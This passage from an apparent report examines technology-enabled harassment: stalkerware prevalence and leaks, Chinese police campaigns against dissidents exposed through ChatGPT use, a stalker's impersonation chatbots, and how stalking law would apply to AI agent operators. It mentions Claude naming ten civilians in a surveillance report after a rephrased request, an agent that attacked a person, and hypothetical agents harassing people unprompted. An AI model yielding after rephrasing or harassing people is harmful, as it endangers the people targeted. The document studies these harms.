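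There is less research on abuse through home devices than through phones. One study cited in *Thwart Me If You Can* identified 39 instances of partner abuse through internet-connected devices, which confirms that it happens but doesn't measure how common it is. It may also be harder to notice than phone abuse, because a person whose thermostat misbehaves is more likely to suspect a fault than abuse.

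### How common it is now

The best recent figures come from a survey in Germany of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services, which an advocacy group published in November 2026. They estimated that technology-related abuse had come up in 51% of their consultations in the previous four weeks, according to Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*. The survey covered abuse by relatives, friends, neighbours and people at work as well as partners.

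*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) reports how often the professionals mentioned each kind of abuse per 100 consultations that involved technology. They mentioned abusers getting into accounts or using the woman's phone 91.2 times, Bluetooth trackers 6.3 times and stalkerware 2.8 times. The most common single method, mentioned 24.3 times, was linking the woman's messaging app to the abuser's computer so that he could read her chats. One consultation can include several methods, so these figures aren't percentages.

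The figures are professionals' estimates, and people with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer. According to the survey report, the numbers probably understate the problem, since some victims are ashamed to mention such abuse and some counsellors don't recognise it. Stalkerware is probably the most undercounted item, because its makers design it to stay hidden, but the undercounting would have to be enormous to account for a gap of more than thirty to one.

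Security companies also publish figures, but they count only what their products find on their customers' devices. Rankiteo's *SpyX, uMobix, Cocospy, mSpy, Spyic and Retina-X*, a company blog post summarising a February 2026 TechCrunch article, says that the security firm Malwarebytes detected less stalkerware in 2023. Experts warned that abusers might be moving to trackers or to methods that are harder to detect. The fall could also mean that fewer people at risk were running the scanner. None of the participants in the New York study had used anti-virus software to look for suspicious apps, so security companies would not have counted their cases.

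Surveys of the general population avoid this problem but provide little detail on methods of abuse. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites US government figures from 2016 and 2017, in which 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men had been stalked by a partner. The figures include stalking that involved no technology.

### Leaks from the companies that sell it

This Week in Security reports that millions of people use stalkerware every day. The reporter's evidence comes largely from the companies' own security failures. Since 2017, at least 26 stalkerware operations have been hacked or have exposed their own data.

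In February 2025 TechCrunch revealed a flaw in three stalkerware apps, Spyzie, Cocospy and Spyic. Anyone who exploited it could see the messages, photos and locations of the people under surveillance, according to Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025). The flaw also exposed about 3.2 million email addresses that customers had entered, though this figure doesn't show how many customers were still spying on anyone. By May the company had taken the apps offline without explanation.

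Other stalkerware apps have leaked data in similar ways. Malwarebytes' *Catwatchful “child monitoring” app exposes victims’ data* recounts how a security researcher found that an app called Spyhide had collected data from tens of thousands of Android devices over a decade. The better-known mSpy has leaked millions of records in several incidents. In 2022, TechCrunch investigated a network of differently branded apps that shared a security flaw. The network was collecting private data from at least 400,000 people, according to EFF, the American digital rights group.

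After a leak, people other than the abuser can read the target's messages. A stranger planning a campaign against her would need to know whom she trusts, how she writes and what she is ashamed of, and a copy of her phone would show all of this. None of the accounts of these leaks describes anyone using the data that way. Searching the records of 400,000 people for useful secrets would once have been tedious, but a language model could do it quickly.

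### Fines and prosecutions

American prosecutors have rarely charged stalkerware makers. In 2014 the maker of an app called StealthGenie pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine. The next conviction came in January 2026, when Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty to one count of making, selling or advertising a device for secretly intercepting communications.

Fleming was unusually easy to prosecute. He promoted pcTattletale in a YouTube video as a way to check on a spouse who might be lying, according to Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. His website advertised the product for spying on partners, though it also warned customers not to use it illegally. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations posed as a marketing partner and dealt with him directly. Investigators concentrated on him because he lived in the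 United States, according to SC Media's *Spyware maker avoids jail time in landmark case*. His was one of more than 100 stalkerware companies that Homeland Security Investigations had been investigating since June 2021.

His company had also exposed its victims. Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026) reports that in 2021 a researcher who tried the app found a weakness in how it stored screenshots from victims' phones. The company closed in 2024 after a data breach. In April 2026 a judge in San Diego fined Fleming $5,000 and sentenced him to supervised release and one day of prison time, which he had already served.

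The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has been more active. In 2019 it settled its first stalkerware case, against Retina-X. In 2021 it banned the maker of SpyFone and its chief executive from the surveillance business. It also ordered the company to delete the data it had secretly collected and notify the people it had spied on. An order like this can close a company, but similar apps are still on sale under other names.

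If the German figures are roughly right, action against stalkerware makers also leaves most of the abuse untouched. Companies can't be prosecuted for offering ordinary features such as family phone plans or messaging that works on a laptop. In those cases legal action has to target the abuser, usually under statutes on stalking or unauthorised access, and the victim has to show that the abuser was the one who logged in.

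### What an agent in the household would change

Freed and colleagues did their interviews years before anyone could give an AI agent free access to a family's accounts. What such an agent would add to the abuse must therefore be inferred from what abusers did by hand and what agents can now do with ordinary permissions.

Stalkerware mostly records information, and the buyer still has to read it, decide what to do and do it himself. The man who sabotaged a woman's job search had to find out about each interview and contact the employer before it took place. An agent with standing access to her email and calendar could do both while he was at work. It could also answer the employer's follow-up questions in her usual style and refer back a month later to what it had told them.

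An autonomous AI agent would probably help a domestic abuser more than it would have helped the Stasi, because the abuser already has the access and knowledge he needs and mainly lacks time and patience. Some abusers have plenty of both, though. Survivors in New York described receiving upwards of 200 text messages a day from people who weren't using agents. Using an agent might also defeat the purpose for a man who wants his partner to know that he is watching.

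A household agent would also be an extreme case of a dual-use app. A family might install one to manage appointments, answer the school's emails and turn down the heating at night. The permissions for any of these tasks could serve a destabilization campaign, and a scanner would find only a legitimate product that somebody in the house had chosen. If the husband set it up, he is the operator, much as he owned the phone on the family plan. His wife might rely on it for reminders and have little reason to question a wrong one.

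On the other hand, agents make mistakes, as the North Carolina engineer found, so a woman who knows that software manages her calendar may suspect the software before she suspects her memory. That would work against somebody trying to make her doubt herself. But her husband could also blame the software if she accused him. Both effects should weaken as agents become more reliable, because a wrong appointment will then look less like a glitch.

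The agent might also leave better evidence than an abuser acting by hand. An abuser who edits a calendar himself may leave only an entry that appears to come from his wife's account. An agent that calls a provider's model sends its instructions to that company, which may keep a copy. The husband could still erase a journal from his wife's tablet, but erasing the provider's records would be much harder.

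## Chinese police operations against dissidents

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", covert work against people and governments that the Chinese authorities consider hostile. OpenAI's records of this use exposed a large set of campaigns against individuals.

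The main source on these operations is OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The status reports it describes were internal documents, like the Stasi's plans. Historians can check a Stasi plan against the rest of the file, but OpenAI had only the user's requests and what it could find on the open internet. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that there is evidence of only one account at the agency. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, compares the user's habit to keeping a diary, but the reports were probably written for superiors, which would have given the user a reason to overstate success.

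### The scale the user claimed

One report described 300 operators working in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams reportedly worked on Chinese networks such as Weibo and on more than 300 foreign platforms, using thousands of accounts, many of them fake. Over time the user mentioned more than 100 tactics. Many were ordinary propaganda, such as flooding a critical discussion with irrelevant posts. Others had more in common with the Stasi's Zersetzung. They included stirring up tension among dissidents and targeting their families and mental health.

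OpenAI concludes that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff, but it can't prove or disprove everything the user wrote. An official could easily have inflated the numbers. But the reports also include failures. In one campaign, the platforms took down almost 200 of the operators' accounts within days, which someone inventing a success would probably have left out.

The general picture also fits earlier accusations. In April 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's national police over a campaign to silence and threaten dissidents in the United States and other countries. According to OpenAI's summary, the allegations include harassing critics from fake accounts, breaking into their livestreams and publishing one dissident's private details. Chinese officers also allegedly recruited a security engineer from a Western communications company. If so, they gained access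 through an insider, as the Stasi often did.

### The false obituary and the lookalike accounts

According to the user, operators harassed the dissident Jie Lijian by making a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone and posting them in bulk. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that mass-produced obituaries and memorial photographs of Jie had spread on the Chinese internet that August. OpenAI also found an X account calling itself the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary on 24 August.

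These traces show that the hoax took place but not who was behind it. Anyone could have read the Voice of America report, so the user might have been describing somebody else's work, and OpenAI doesn't attribute the X account to any particular operation.

A relative in China who can't easily reach a dissident may believe a false obituary of him, and the dissident then has to spend time reassuring people. He could also reasonably take the obituary as a threat.

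The operation against another dissident, Hui Bo, relied on X's rules. The user claimed that operators had posted abusive replies to Hui, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about what he wrote. X had supposedly restricted his account as a result. Operators had also created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for Hui would find a fake.

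When OpenAI checked on 29 November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and X's search results showed many other accounts with his name and picture. Some gave an email address and phone number that did not appear on his real profile. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had filed the complaints, since only X could see them.

If the user described events accurately, X's moderators acted much like the police in Pankow, who spread a rumour about a pastor by investigating it. The moderators didn't need to know who was behind the complaints. Hui had really written the replies, so a moderator who looked one up would have found it. The restriction and the lookalike accounts would also have reinforced each other, because a reader who doubted a lookalike would have had trouble finding the real account to compare it with.

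Operators apparently tried to do the same on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, before the dissidents had started using it. The user said teams had created accounts there in the names of leading dissidents for this purpose. OpenAI found five accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui, all created on 5 December 2024. Smaller batches of accounts imitated Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's central school, and Li Ying, better known online as "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher".

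In another case, operators said they had tied three dissidents to a sex scandal. One had previously been accused of sexual abuse, and the operators invented claims linking the other two to that accusation. This resembles the Stasi's advice to mix claims people can check with ones nobody can refute. From about mid-2023, posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube and other sites named the three together, often in pornographic and homophobic language.

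The user also described a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. The user called it the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 and linked to Spamouflage, a Chinese network of fake accounts. Meta had already attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

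### False officials and pressure on families

The user's own account is the only evidence for the claims about direct contact with targets. The user wrote that Chinese operators once posed as US immigration officials and warned an unnamed dissident, who apparently lived in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. The user also wrote that operators forged documents from a US county court and presented them to a social media company, hoping it would take something down. A Chinese security official reportedly said that this attempt was never completed but showed potential.

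The immigration story, though unconfirmed, matters for AI agents because an immigrant may fear an immigration officer she has never met. A stranger who can't pass as her friend might therefore still pass as an official. She could check by calling the real agency, but she may not want to if she fears deportation.

If the operators made their threat in person, they needed people in the country, and China seems to have had some there. *Chinese diaspora, activists in US face growing transnational repression* (IANS, 2026) reports that a court convicted a New York man in May 2026 of acting as an unregistered agent of the Chinese government. Prosecutors alleged that he had run a "secret police station" in Manhattan. His case is separate from the user's story but makes it somewhat more plausible.

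Inside China, the police do not need to impersonate anyone. The user described how officers might make false accusations against a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up posters about the suspect in the suspect's home town. In one case, plain-clothes officers reportedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures as if they were authentic. If the critic saw the pictures, they might have concluded that the neighbours had turned against the family.

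Chinese police can put pressure on a dissident abroad by threatening relatives in China, an option that a foreign stalker or an eBay executive would not have had. *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues, 2026) describes such threats as a specific feature of how the government monitors its citizens and diaspora overseas, and calls them "coercion-by-proxy". This supports the general pattern in the status reports, but not the particular story about the posters. AI would add little to this kind of pressure, because a police visit to a dissident's parents is already more frightening than a message written by a language model.

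### The campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and became prime minister soon afterwards. The plan's six elements included accusing her of far-right leanings and sending Japanese politicians complaints about her from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. The campaign was aimed at the Japanese public, so it was closer to ordinary propaganda than the operations against dissidents were.

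ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October the user returned and asked it to polish a status report, clearly on the same campaign. The report covered five of the six topics, omitting only Inner Mongolia. It also claimed that the operators had launched a set of hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI found posts from late October on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv that used that hashtag alongside memes attacking Takaichi. Hardly anyone had used the hashtag, so the user is unlikely to have learned of it from the news, whereas they could have learned of Jie's obituary that way. This is the best evidence that the user had inside knowledge of the operations.

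The same hashtag is also connected to the campaigns against dissidents. An X account that used it in five posts in November had previously been active only in January 2025, when it posted nine replies insulting Li Ying and Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group whose study Li had quoted. The user had described attacks on both Li and the group.

The refusal apparently did not stop the campaign. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the operators probably used Chinese models on their own computers instead, where no provider could monitor them. They may not have needed a model for the planning, since the user had already supplied all six elements. The campaign still attracted little attention. By late November, none of the videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views.

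### What AI did and what people did

The status reports mention using AI to monitor, profile targets, translate, create content and handle internal paperwork. Most of this seems to have run on open-weight models. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two language models developed in China, and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also said that some of the false complaints to platforms included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence.

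The operators used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. The posts that OpenAI traced online did not appear to come from its models, although some of the cartoons of Takaichi were labeled as AI-generated. The operators can't have used either of the two Chinese language models for Jie's obituary, which spread more than a year before those models came out.

An unsigned *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* welcomed the findings as confirmation that the Communist Party had been using AI against dissidents such as Li Ying for years. This overstates the evidence. The harassment is certainly years old, but OpenAI had much less evidence about AI's role in it. CyberScoop describes the threat actors in OpenAI's report as mostly still experimenting with AI and using it in limited ways to amplify their existing work.

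Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an AI system chose a target or ran a campaign on its own, but agents could take over a lot of the operators' work. Running dozens of fake Hui Bo accounts and filing complaints about the real one is repetitive desk work. With agents, a province that now employs 300 people for this work might need far fewer, but it would still need officers to put up posters and visit landlords.

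### Low reach and silent dissidents

In one update, the user wrote that their unit had posted over 50,000 times on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments, which is a poor result if the aim was to change public opinion.

Engagement, such as shares and comments, is a poor measure of harm to individuals, because much of the work against them had to reach only one person. Only the dissident had to hear the false immigration officer, and a complaint to a landlord works if the landlord reads it. The user also described sending terrorist images to the owner of a pro-Taiwan X account by private message, which other people could not see, share or comment on.

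A post with a few dozen readers would barely affect the Chinese unit's statistics, but it could still distress its target if those readers were her neighbours. Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist who fled to Britain, was targeted through letters to people who knew her. The Fuller Project reports that her former neighbours received letters, supposedly from the police, offering £95,000 to anyone who would hand her over to the Chinese embassy. Later, somebody sent letters containing sexualised deepfakes of her to people in the place where she had lived. Lau said that at first she felt uneasy even going out and seeing her former neighbours, because the images looked authentic and she didn't know who believed them.

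The evidence that the Chinese operations silenced people is weaker. The user reported that the harassment had made some dissidents lose followers, post less or give up entirely. OpenAI thinks these claims should be taken seriously, but the user had an obvious reason to make them. At the end of November 2025, the accounts of Li Ying, Hui Bo and the pro-Taiwan user were all still active.

Those three don't settle the matter, because investigators are much more likely to find a dissident who is still posting than one who gave up and deleted everything. A dissident can also keep posting while sleeping badly and losing friends. Better evidence comes from interviews by researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to activists. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) reports their finding that digital threats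 from governments cause fear and isolation, and lead people to censor themselves and withdraw from advocacy. The interviews don't show how many dissidents this police force silenced.

### China's response and later cases

The day after OpenAI published its findings, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told reporters that she was not familiar with the matter and saw no basis for the accusation, according to Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. When OpenAI published another report in June 2026, the Chinese Embassy in Washington said it opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent*. Neither response addressed the hashtag or the lookalike accounts.

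The June case, described in OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), involved a group of accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology firm working for provincial governments. The team wrote mostly about American electricity prices but also targeted Li Ying and other Chinese commentators. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li. The team also asked for code to automate logging in and managing interactions on several platforms, routine work that the police operators seem to have had people do.

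AI played a more visible part in a campaign against Laura Harth, a researcher in Europe known for exposing China's overseas police stations. IANS's *China broadens transnational repression, targets global digital rights movement* (2026) quotes the German think tank MERICS as saying that the campaign, which became public in May 2026, relied on AI-generated sexualised images. MERICS blames Beijing. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) also noted an increase in AI-powered harassment of dissidents, including deepfakes of women.

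In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published findings on misuse of its model Claude, which cover several governments. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* describes one state-linked operation that had planned mass complaints and bot activity against journalists at an exile news outlet. Claude refused several of its requests, including one for fake personas at scale, and there is no sign that anyone carried out the plan. Another operation had prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that it had used them on real targets before losing access to Claude. In a domestic surveillance case, Claude first refused to produce a report, then gave guidance naming ten civilians after the user rephrased the request.

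Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper but wasn't changing whom governments target, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The choice of targets may still change. The people in OpenAI's account whose names are public are mostly well-known critics, and a police force with a limited number of operators has good reason to concentrate on them. If agents did most of the work, it could also pursue someone with forty followers who once shared a post the police objected to. That person would have less help than Li Ying and less reason to suspect the police when things started going wrong.

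## The stalker who made chatbots impersonate his victim

James Florence, an IT worker in Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed women he knew for about sixteen years and did nearly all of it by hand. Towards the end, he set up chatbots that impersonated one of these women to strangers and could tell them where she lived. Florence pleaded guilty, and most of the facts here come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which he and the prosecutors both accepted.

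### Seven years of harassment

The woman was a university professor whom the court papers do not name. She met Florence through a mutual friend, and he came to parties at her house between 2015 and 2017, according to Plymouth Independent's *Plymouth man allegedly cyberstalked professor online for years*. Investigators believe he photographed her underwear there. In late 2017 he posed as her in a Craigslist advertisement for casual sex that included a photograph of the underwear.

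Florence then opened Twitter accounts that linked such photographs to her real account, which she had to delete. In 2023 and 2024 he created at least seven Reddit accounts with her name and pictures. He published her driver's licence, home address, passwords and a list of the colours she had dyed her hair. On a forum for shaming women, he allegedly posted 128 images, some of them fake nudes, 687 times in total in just over a year. That count comes from court records quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform to Dox and Harass*.

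He got strangers to do much of the harassing. His captions urged them to share the pictures and humiliate her, and some wrote to her. At least two emails threatened to send the pictures to her colleagues and students unless she met the sender's demands, which included sexual images. By his arrest in September 2024, she had received at least 60 distressing texts, emails or calls from people she didn't know.

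### What the chatbots did

Between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence made at least three chatbots of the professor. He used CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI, according to McGlynn and colleagues' Swansea University report on chatbots and violence against women. On both platforms, a user writes a description of a character, and a language model plays that character for other people who open a chat.

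Florence's description included the professor's date of birth, address, job, education and hobbies. It also covered how she usually dressed, where her husband worked and the date her mother died. If someone asked one of the bots where she lived, it could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?" CrushOn.AI's rules banned real-life images, including those of people a user knew personally. The site also advertised chats with "no filter", and part of it ran on a modified, uncensored version of Facebook's Llama model, as 404 Media reported.

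Earlier stalkers had also used online advertisements to send strangers to a victim's door. eBay's security team did this to the Steiners, and some of the abusers in the New York study did it to their own victims. But if a man replied to ask whether the offer was real, the stalker had to write back as the victim and remember what he had said last time. Florence's bots could carry on these conversations with several people at once while he was at work or asleep, and they had enough true details to sound convincing.

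It is unclear how many people the chatbots fooled. The agreed statement describes what the bots could say but doesn't record how many people asked. Visitors to these sites knew they were talking to software, so a man who received an address might well have thought it was part of the fiction. McGlynn and colleagues write that the bot's invitation led strangers to pull into the professor's driveway and park outside her house. But Florence had posted the same address on other websites, and some of the strangers may have found it there.

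He also seems to have wanted a version of her for himself. The built-in chatbot on his Snapchat account had an avatar that closely resembled the professor in one of her own photographs. The student who stalked staff at an English college also made AI versions of his victims to talk to.

### How far this was from an agent

The bots could only reply to people who started a chat with them. They had no email account or browser, so they couldn't look for people to send to the house, write to the professor's employer or open a new account when a site closed an old one. Florence chose the target, collected the information and decided where to publish it.

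McGlynn's team classifies the case as "chatbot-enabled", its term for abuse that a chatbot helps a user commit. The term fits a man who asks a chatbot how to follow his ex-girlfriend better than it fits Florence, whose bots carried out a small part of the abuse themselves by telling strangers, in his victim's name, to come over. The team also warns that agents could run harassment campaigns themselves, but the research behind this forecast is thin. Of the more than 2,300 studies the team reviewed, only 12 dealt with chatbots and violence against women, and it interviewed 15 experts but no victims.

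The rest of Florence's record better shows what an agent might have added. He used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms across all his victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women Over the Course* (2025). That is about four accounts a year over sixteen years, and an agent that can open accounts itself could do so faster. He had already automated a little of the watching by setting up alerts for any change to the entries of at least two of the women on a website that collects personal data.

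### The other women and the sentence

When FBI agents searched Florence's home and devices, they found evidence of at least six more victims. These victims included a relative, a former co-worker, a former partner and the daughter of another victim, Plymouth Independent reported. Two were minors when the harassment began. He took over one woman's Facebook account in about 2012 and was still using it in November 2022. He made a false account with fake nude pictures of another victim and added her friends and classmates to it. People at school teased her about the pictures.

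One woman had known Florence for almost twenty years and had considered him a close friend for much of that time. After she learned of the fake accounts, she was nervous even at the grocery store, in case someone there thought they had talked to her online. Learning that he was responsible had "shaken up [her] belief system". Her reaction resembles that of Carmen Lau, who didn't know which of her former neighbours believed the deepfakes. Both women could no longer tell what other people believed about them, but neither seems to have doubted her own memory, as the targets of gaslighting do.

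Florence knew a lot about computers and tried to hide his identity, but FBI specialists traced some of the Twitter accounts to a Google account. AT&T's records connected that account's recovery phone number to him. An FBI agent also reviewed the subscriber information for one of the chatbots and spoke to an administrator. The platform had kept records that could help identify the person behind the bot.

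In April 2025 Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. In July Judge Richard Stearns sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and his lawyer for 57 months, according to the Plymouth Independent. The sentence doesn't show what a court would give for the stalking alone, since each stalking count carried at most five years and the child pornography count up to twenty. It may also not reflect every victim, since the stalking charges covered seven women and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) refers to more than a dozen.

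### A student in Georgia

A more recent case involved simpler technology but came closer to a destabilization campaign. In June 2026 a grand jury indicted a 21-year-old New York man on one count of cyberstalking a college student in Georgia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* (2026) describes the allegations, which prosecutors still have to prove.

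Between January and March 2025, he allegedly used fake accounts to spread the lie that the student was racist. Posing as the student, he then sent racist messages to student groups at the college, which would have seemed to confirm the lie. He also allegedly posted AI-generated nude images from accounts that appeared to be the student's own. He used more fake accounts on an online forum to direct members of the community to this material.

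If this is what happened, AI only made the pictures and a person did the rest. The messages to the student groups probably mattered more than the pictures, because anyone who had heard the rumour could now read what looked like proof. The New York man allegedly needed only accounts with the right name, whereas the Stasi needed an informer who could pass as a Jehovah's Witness to spread its story about the pastor in Pankow. The campaign lasted three months, and prosecutors mention little more than a dozen messages with images and racist comments, so one person could manage it without an agent. An agent would be more useful to someone who wanted to do this for a year or target ten students.

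### What American prosecutors have to prove

Prosecutors charged Florence under the federal stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. 2261A. To be guilty, a defendant must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate another person, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. He must also use the mail, the internet or some other channel of interstate commerce, and engage in a "course of conduct", defined as a pattern of two or more acts that show a continuity of purpose. His conduct must either put the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause, attempt to cause or be reasonably expected to cause substantial emotional distress. Prosecutors used the emotional distress provision against Florence.

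Florence's captions were strong evidence of intent. The chatbots raised no special difficulty, because he wrote their descriptions and published them himself. It didn't matter whether he ever saw the conversations. In a similar case without AI, *United States v. Sayer* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a Maine man who had posted advertisements and false profiles of his former girlfriend. The posts led men to come to her home expecting sex, and he was responsible even though he never went to the door himself.

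The wording on distress helps with hidden campaigns because a court can ask whether the conduct was likely to distress the victim, even if she never learns that anyone is behind it. A woman whose appointments keep moving, for example, may blame herself.

Intent is a bigger obstacle. In *United States v. Yung* (2022), another appeals court held that to "harass" someone under this statute means to distress them by threatening, intimidating or the like. Secretly editing someone's calendar doesn't threaten them, though a prosecutor could argue that making a woman think she is losing her memory is close enough to intimidation, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow *Yung*. But a campaign of small, quiet acts would be harder to prosecute under this statute than Florence's was, even if it did more damage.

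### Three people who run an agent

AI agents make the intent problem worse, because the operator who sets the goal may not choose the agent's acts. How the statute would apply depends mostly on what the operator wanted and knew.

Suppose a man tells an agent to frighten a former colleague until she leaves her job. The agent finds her new employer, invents four customers and sends complaints and threats for two months. The man never reads any of it, but he is probably still guilty. Another federal provision, 18 U.S.C. 2, treats someone who wilfully causes another to commit a criminal act as if he had done it himself, and it would be odd if he could escape liability by using software instead of a person. His lawyer might argue that he gave only one instruction and the statute requires two acts, but that argument looks weak because he caused every message the agent sent.

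Suppose a landlord tells an agent to get a former tenant to remove a bad review. On its own, the agent writes to her under several names and then contacts her employer. She complains to the landlord twice, and he doesn't respond. He didn't intend to harass anyone when he set the goal, and carelessness isn't enough under the federal statute. But if he read the complaints and left the agent running because he hoped the pressure would work, a jury could infer that he intended the harassment by then. A jury probably couldn't infer this if the complaints went to a spam folder. The case could depend on the action log, which records what the agent read, wrote and did, and on whether the landlord had opened the agent's reports.

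The third operator has an agent that answers his email and maintains some software, and the agent starts harassing a stranger without his knowledge. He didn't intend to harass anyone, so he hasn't committed this crime. Prosecutors can't charge the agent because it isn't a legal person. An outsider who had taken control of the agent could be guilty, but otherwise nobody is. The stranger might still bring a civil claim, perhaps against the provider.

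An operator who ordered an attack can claim to have known nothing about it, and the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh denies ordering it to. To convict, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the operator ordered the attack or otherwise intended it. Florence had written his intentions in the captions and kept the pictures on his phone. With an agent, the best evidence may be one sentence in a log, which would be lost if the operator deleted the log and no provider had a copy.

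### How English and European law differ

English law would probably make it easier to hold the landlord liable. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers people who ought to have known that their course of conduct amounted to harassment, even if they did not. A reasonable landlord would have checked after two complaints. The Act also allows victims to sue. McGlynn and colleagues describe a claim against British Gas, which sent a former customer a series of threatening letters, apparently because of a fault in its computer system. The Court of Appeal found that the company could be liable for harassment.

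In England, section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 also makes controlling or coercive behaviour an offence. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect on the victim, such as distress that substantially disrupts her daily life, and the defendant must have known, or ought to have known, that it would. No threat is necessary, so the offence suits gaslighting better than the American statute does. But the two people must be "personally connected", for example as spouses, former partners or relatives. The offence could apply to a husband who used a household agent to cut his wife off from her friends, but it would not cover what Florence did to the professor, who knew him only socially.

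McGlynn's team thought it unlikely that a chatbot that manipulates its own user could commit this offence. Besides the problem of the personal connection, most of the relevant offences require a guilty mind, and it makes little sense to ask what a chatbot knew or intended.

The European Union's 2024 directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence requires member states to criminalize several kinds of online abuse by June 2027. Two of the offences closely match what Florence did. One is publishing fake sexual images of a person without their consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The other is publishing someone's personal data to incite others to harm them physically or psychologically. The directive is less useful against quiet campaigns. It defines cyberstalking as repeatedly tracking or monitoring a person by electronic means, and its harassment offence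 focuses on threats, public abuse and unwanted sexual images. Neither offence covers sending a friend a false message to cancel dinner. The offences also require intentional conduct, so the operator who knew nothing would usually avoid liability here too.

### New law in 2025 and 2026

Recent American law has addressed images more than agents. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including AI forgeries. In 2026 an Ohio man was sentenced to 15 years in prison after pleading guilty to cyberstalking, publishing such forgeries and producing obscene material depicting child abuse, WHIO-TV reported. Had the Act existed in time, it would have covered many of Florence's pictures but not his chatbots' conversations. The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026 concerned agents, but it addressed who "accesses" a computer under the hacking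 law, not stalking. There is no confirmed case of an agent running a destabilization campaign, so judges have had little occasion to decide whose intent counts.

McGlynn and colleagues propose avoiding the problem of intent by creating a new offence of dangerous deployment of an AI chatbot. It would apply to companies or individuals who release a dangerous system without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. They compare it to dangerous driving and to being in charge of a dangerous dog, where the law punishes people for the risk they create. The proposal is mainly aimed at chatbots and their providers, but they argue for the same approach to agents. If Parliament extended the offence to people who run agents, a prosecutor wouldn't need to show that the third operator wanted to hurt anyone. The court would ask what he had let the agent do and how often he had checked on it.

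## Two stalkers whose ChatGPT accounts were flagged

In the Florence case, the FBI had to get records from a chatbot platform. In two later cases, OpenAI flagged a man's ChatGPT account before police had arrested him. Darren Zhou, in Florida, had described a plan to kill. OpenAI passed his messages to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening his former girlfriend. The other man, in California, had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on what was wrong with his former girlfriend. According to a lawsuit, OpenAI closed his account, restored it a day later and took no visible action when she asked for help.

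The Californian woman sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026 under the name Jane Doe. Most of what is public about her case comes from the *Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Edelson PC, so its claims about the man, ChatGPT and OpenAI are allegations. Doe had not seen his chat logs when she sued, so she relied on documents he had sent her, his own descriptions of his chats, and his emails with OpenAI, on which he had secretly copied her. Her evidence is therefore stronger on what OpenAI wrote to him than on what ChatGPT did.

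### The reports on Jane Doe

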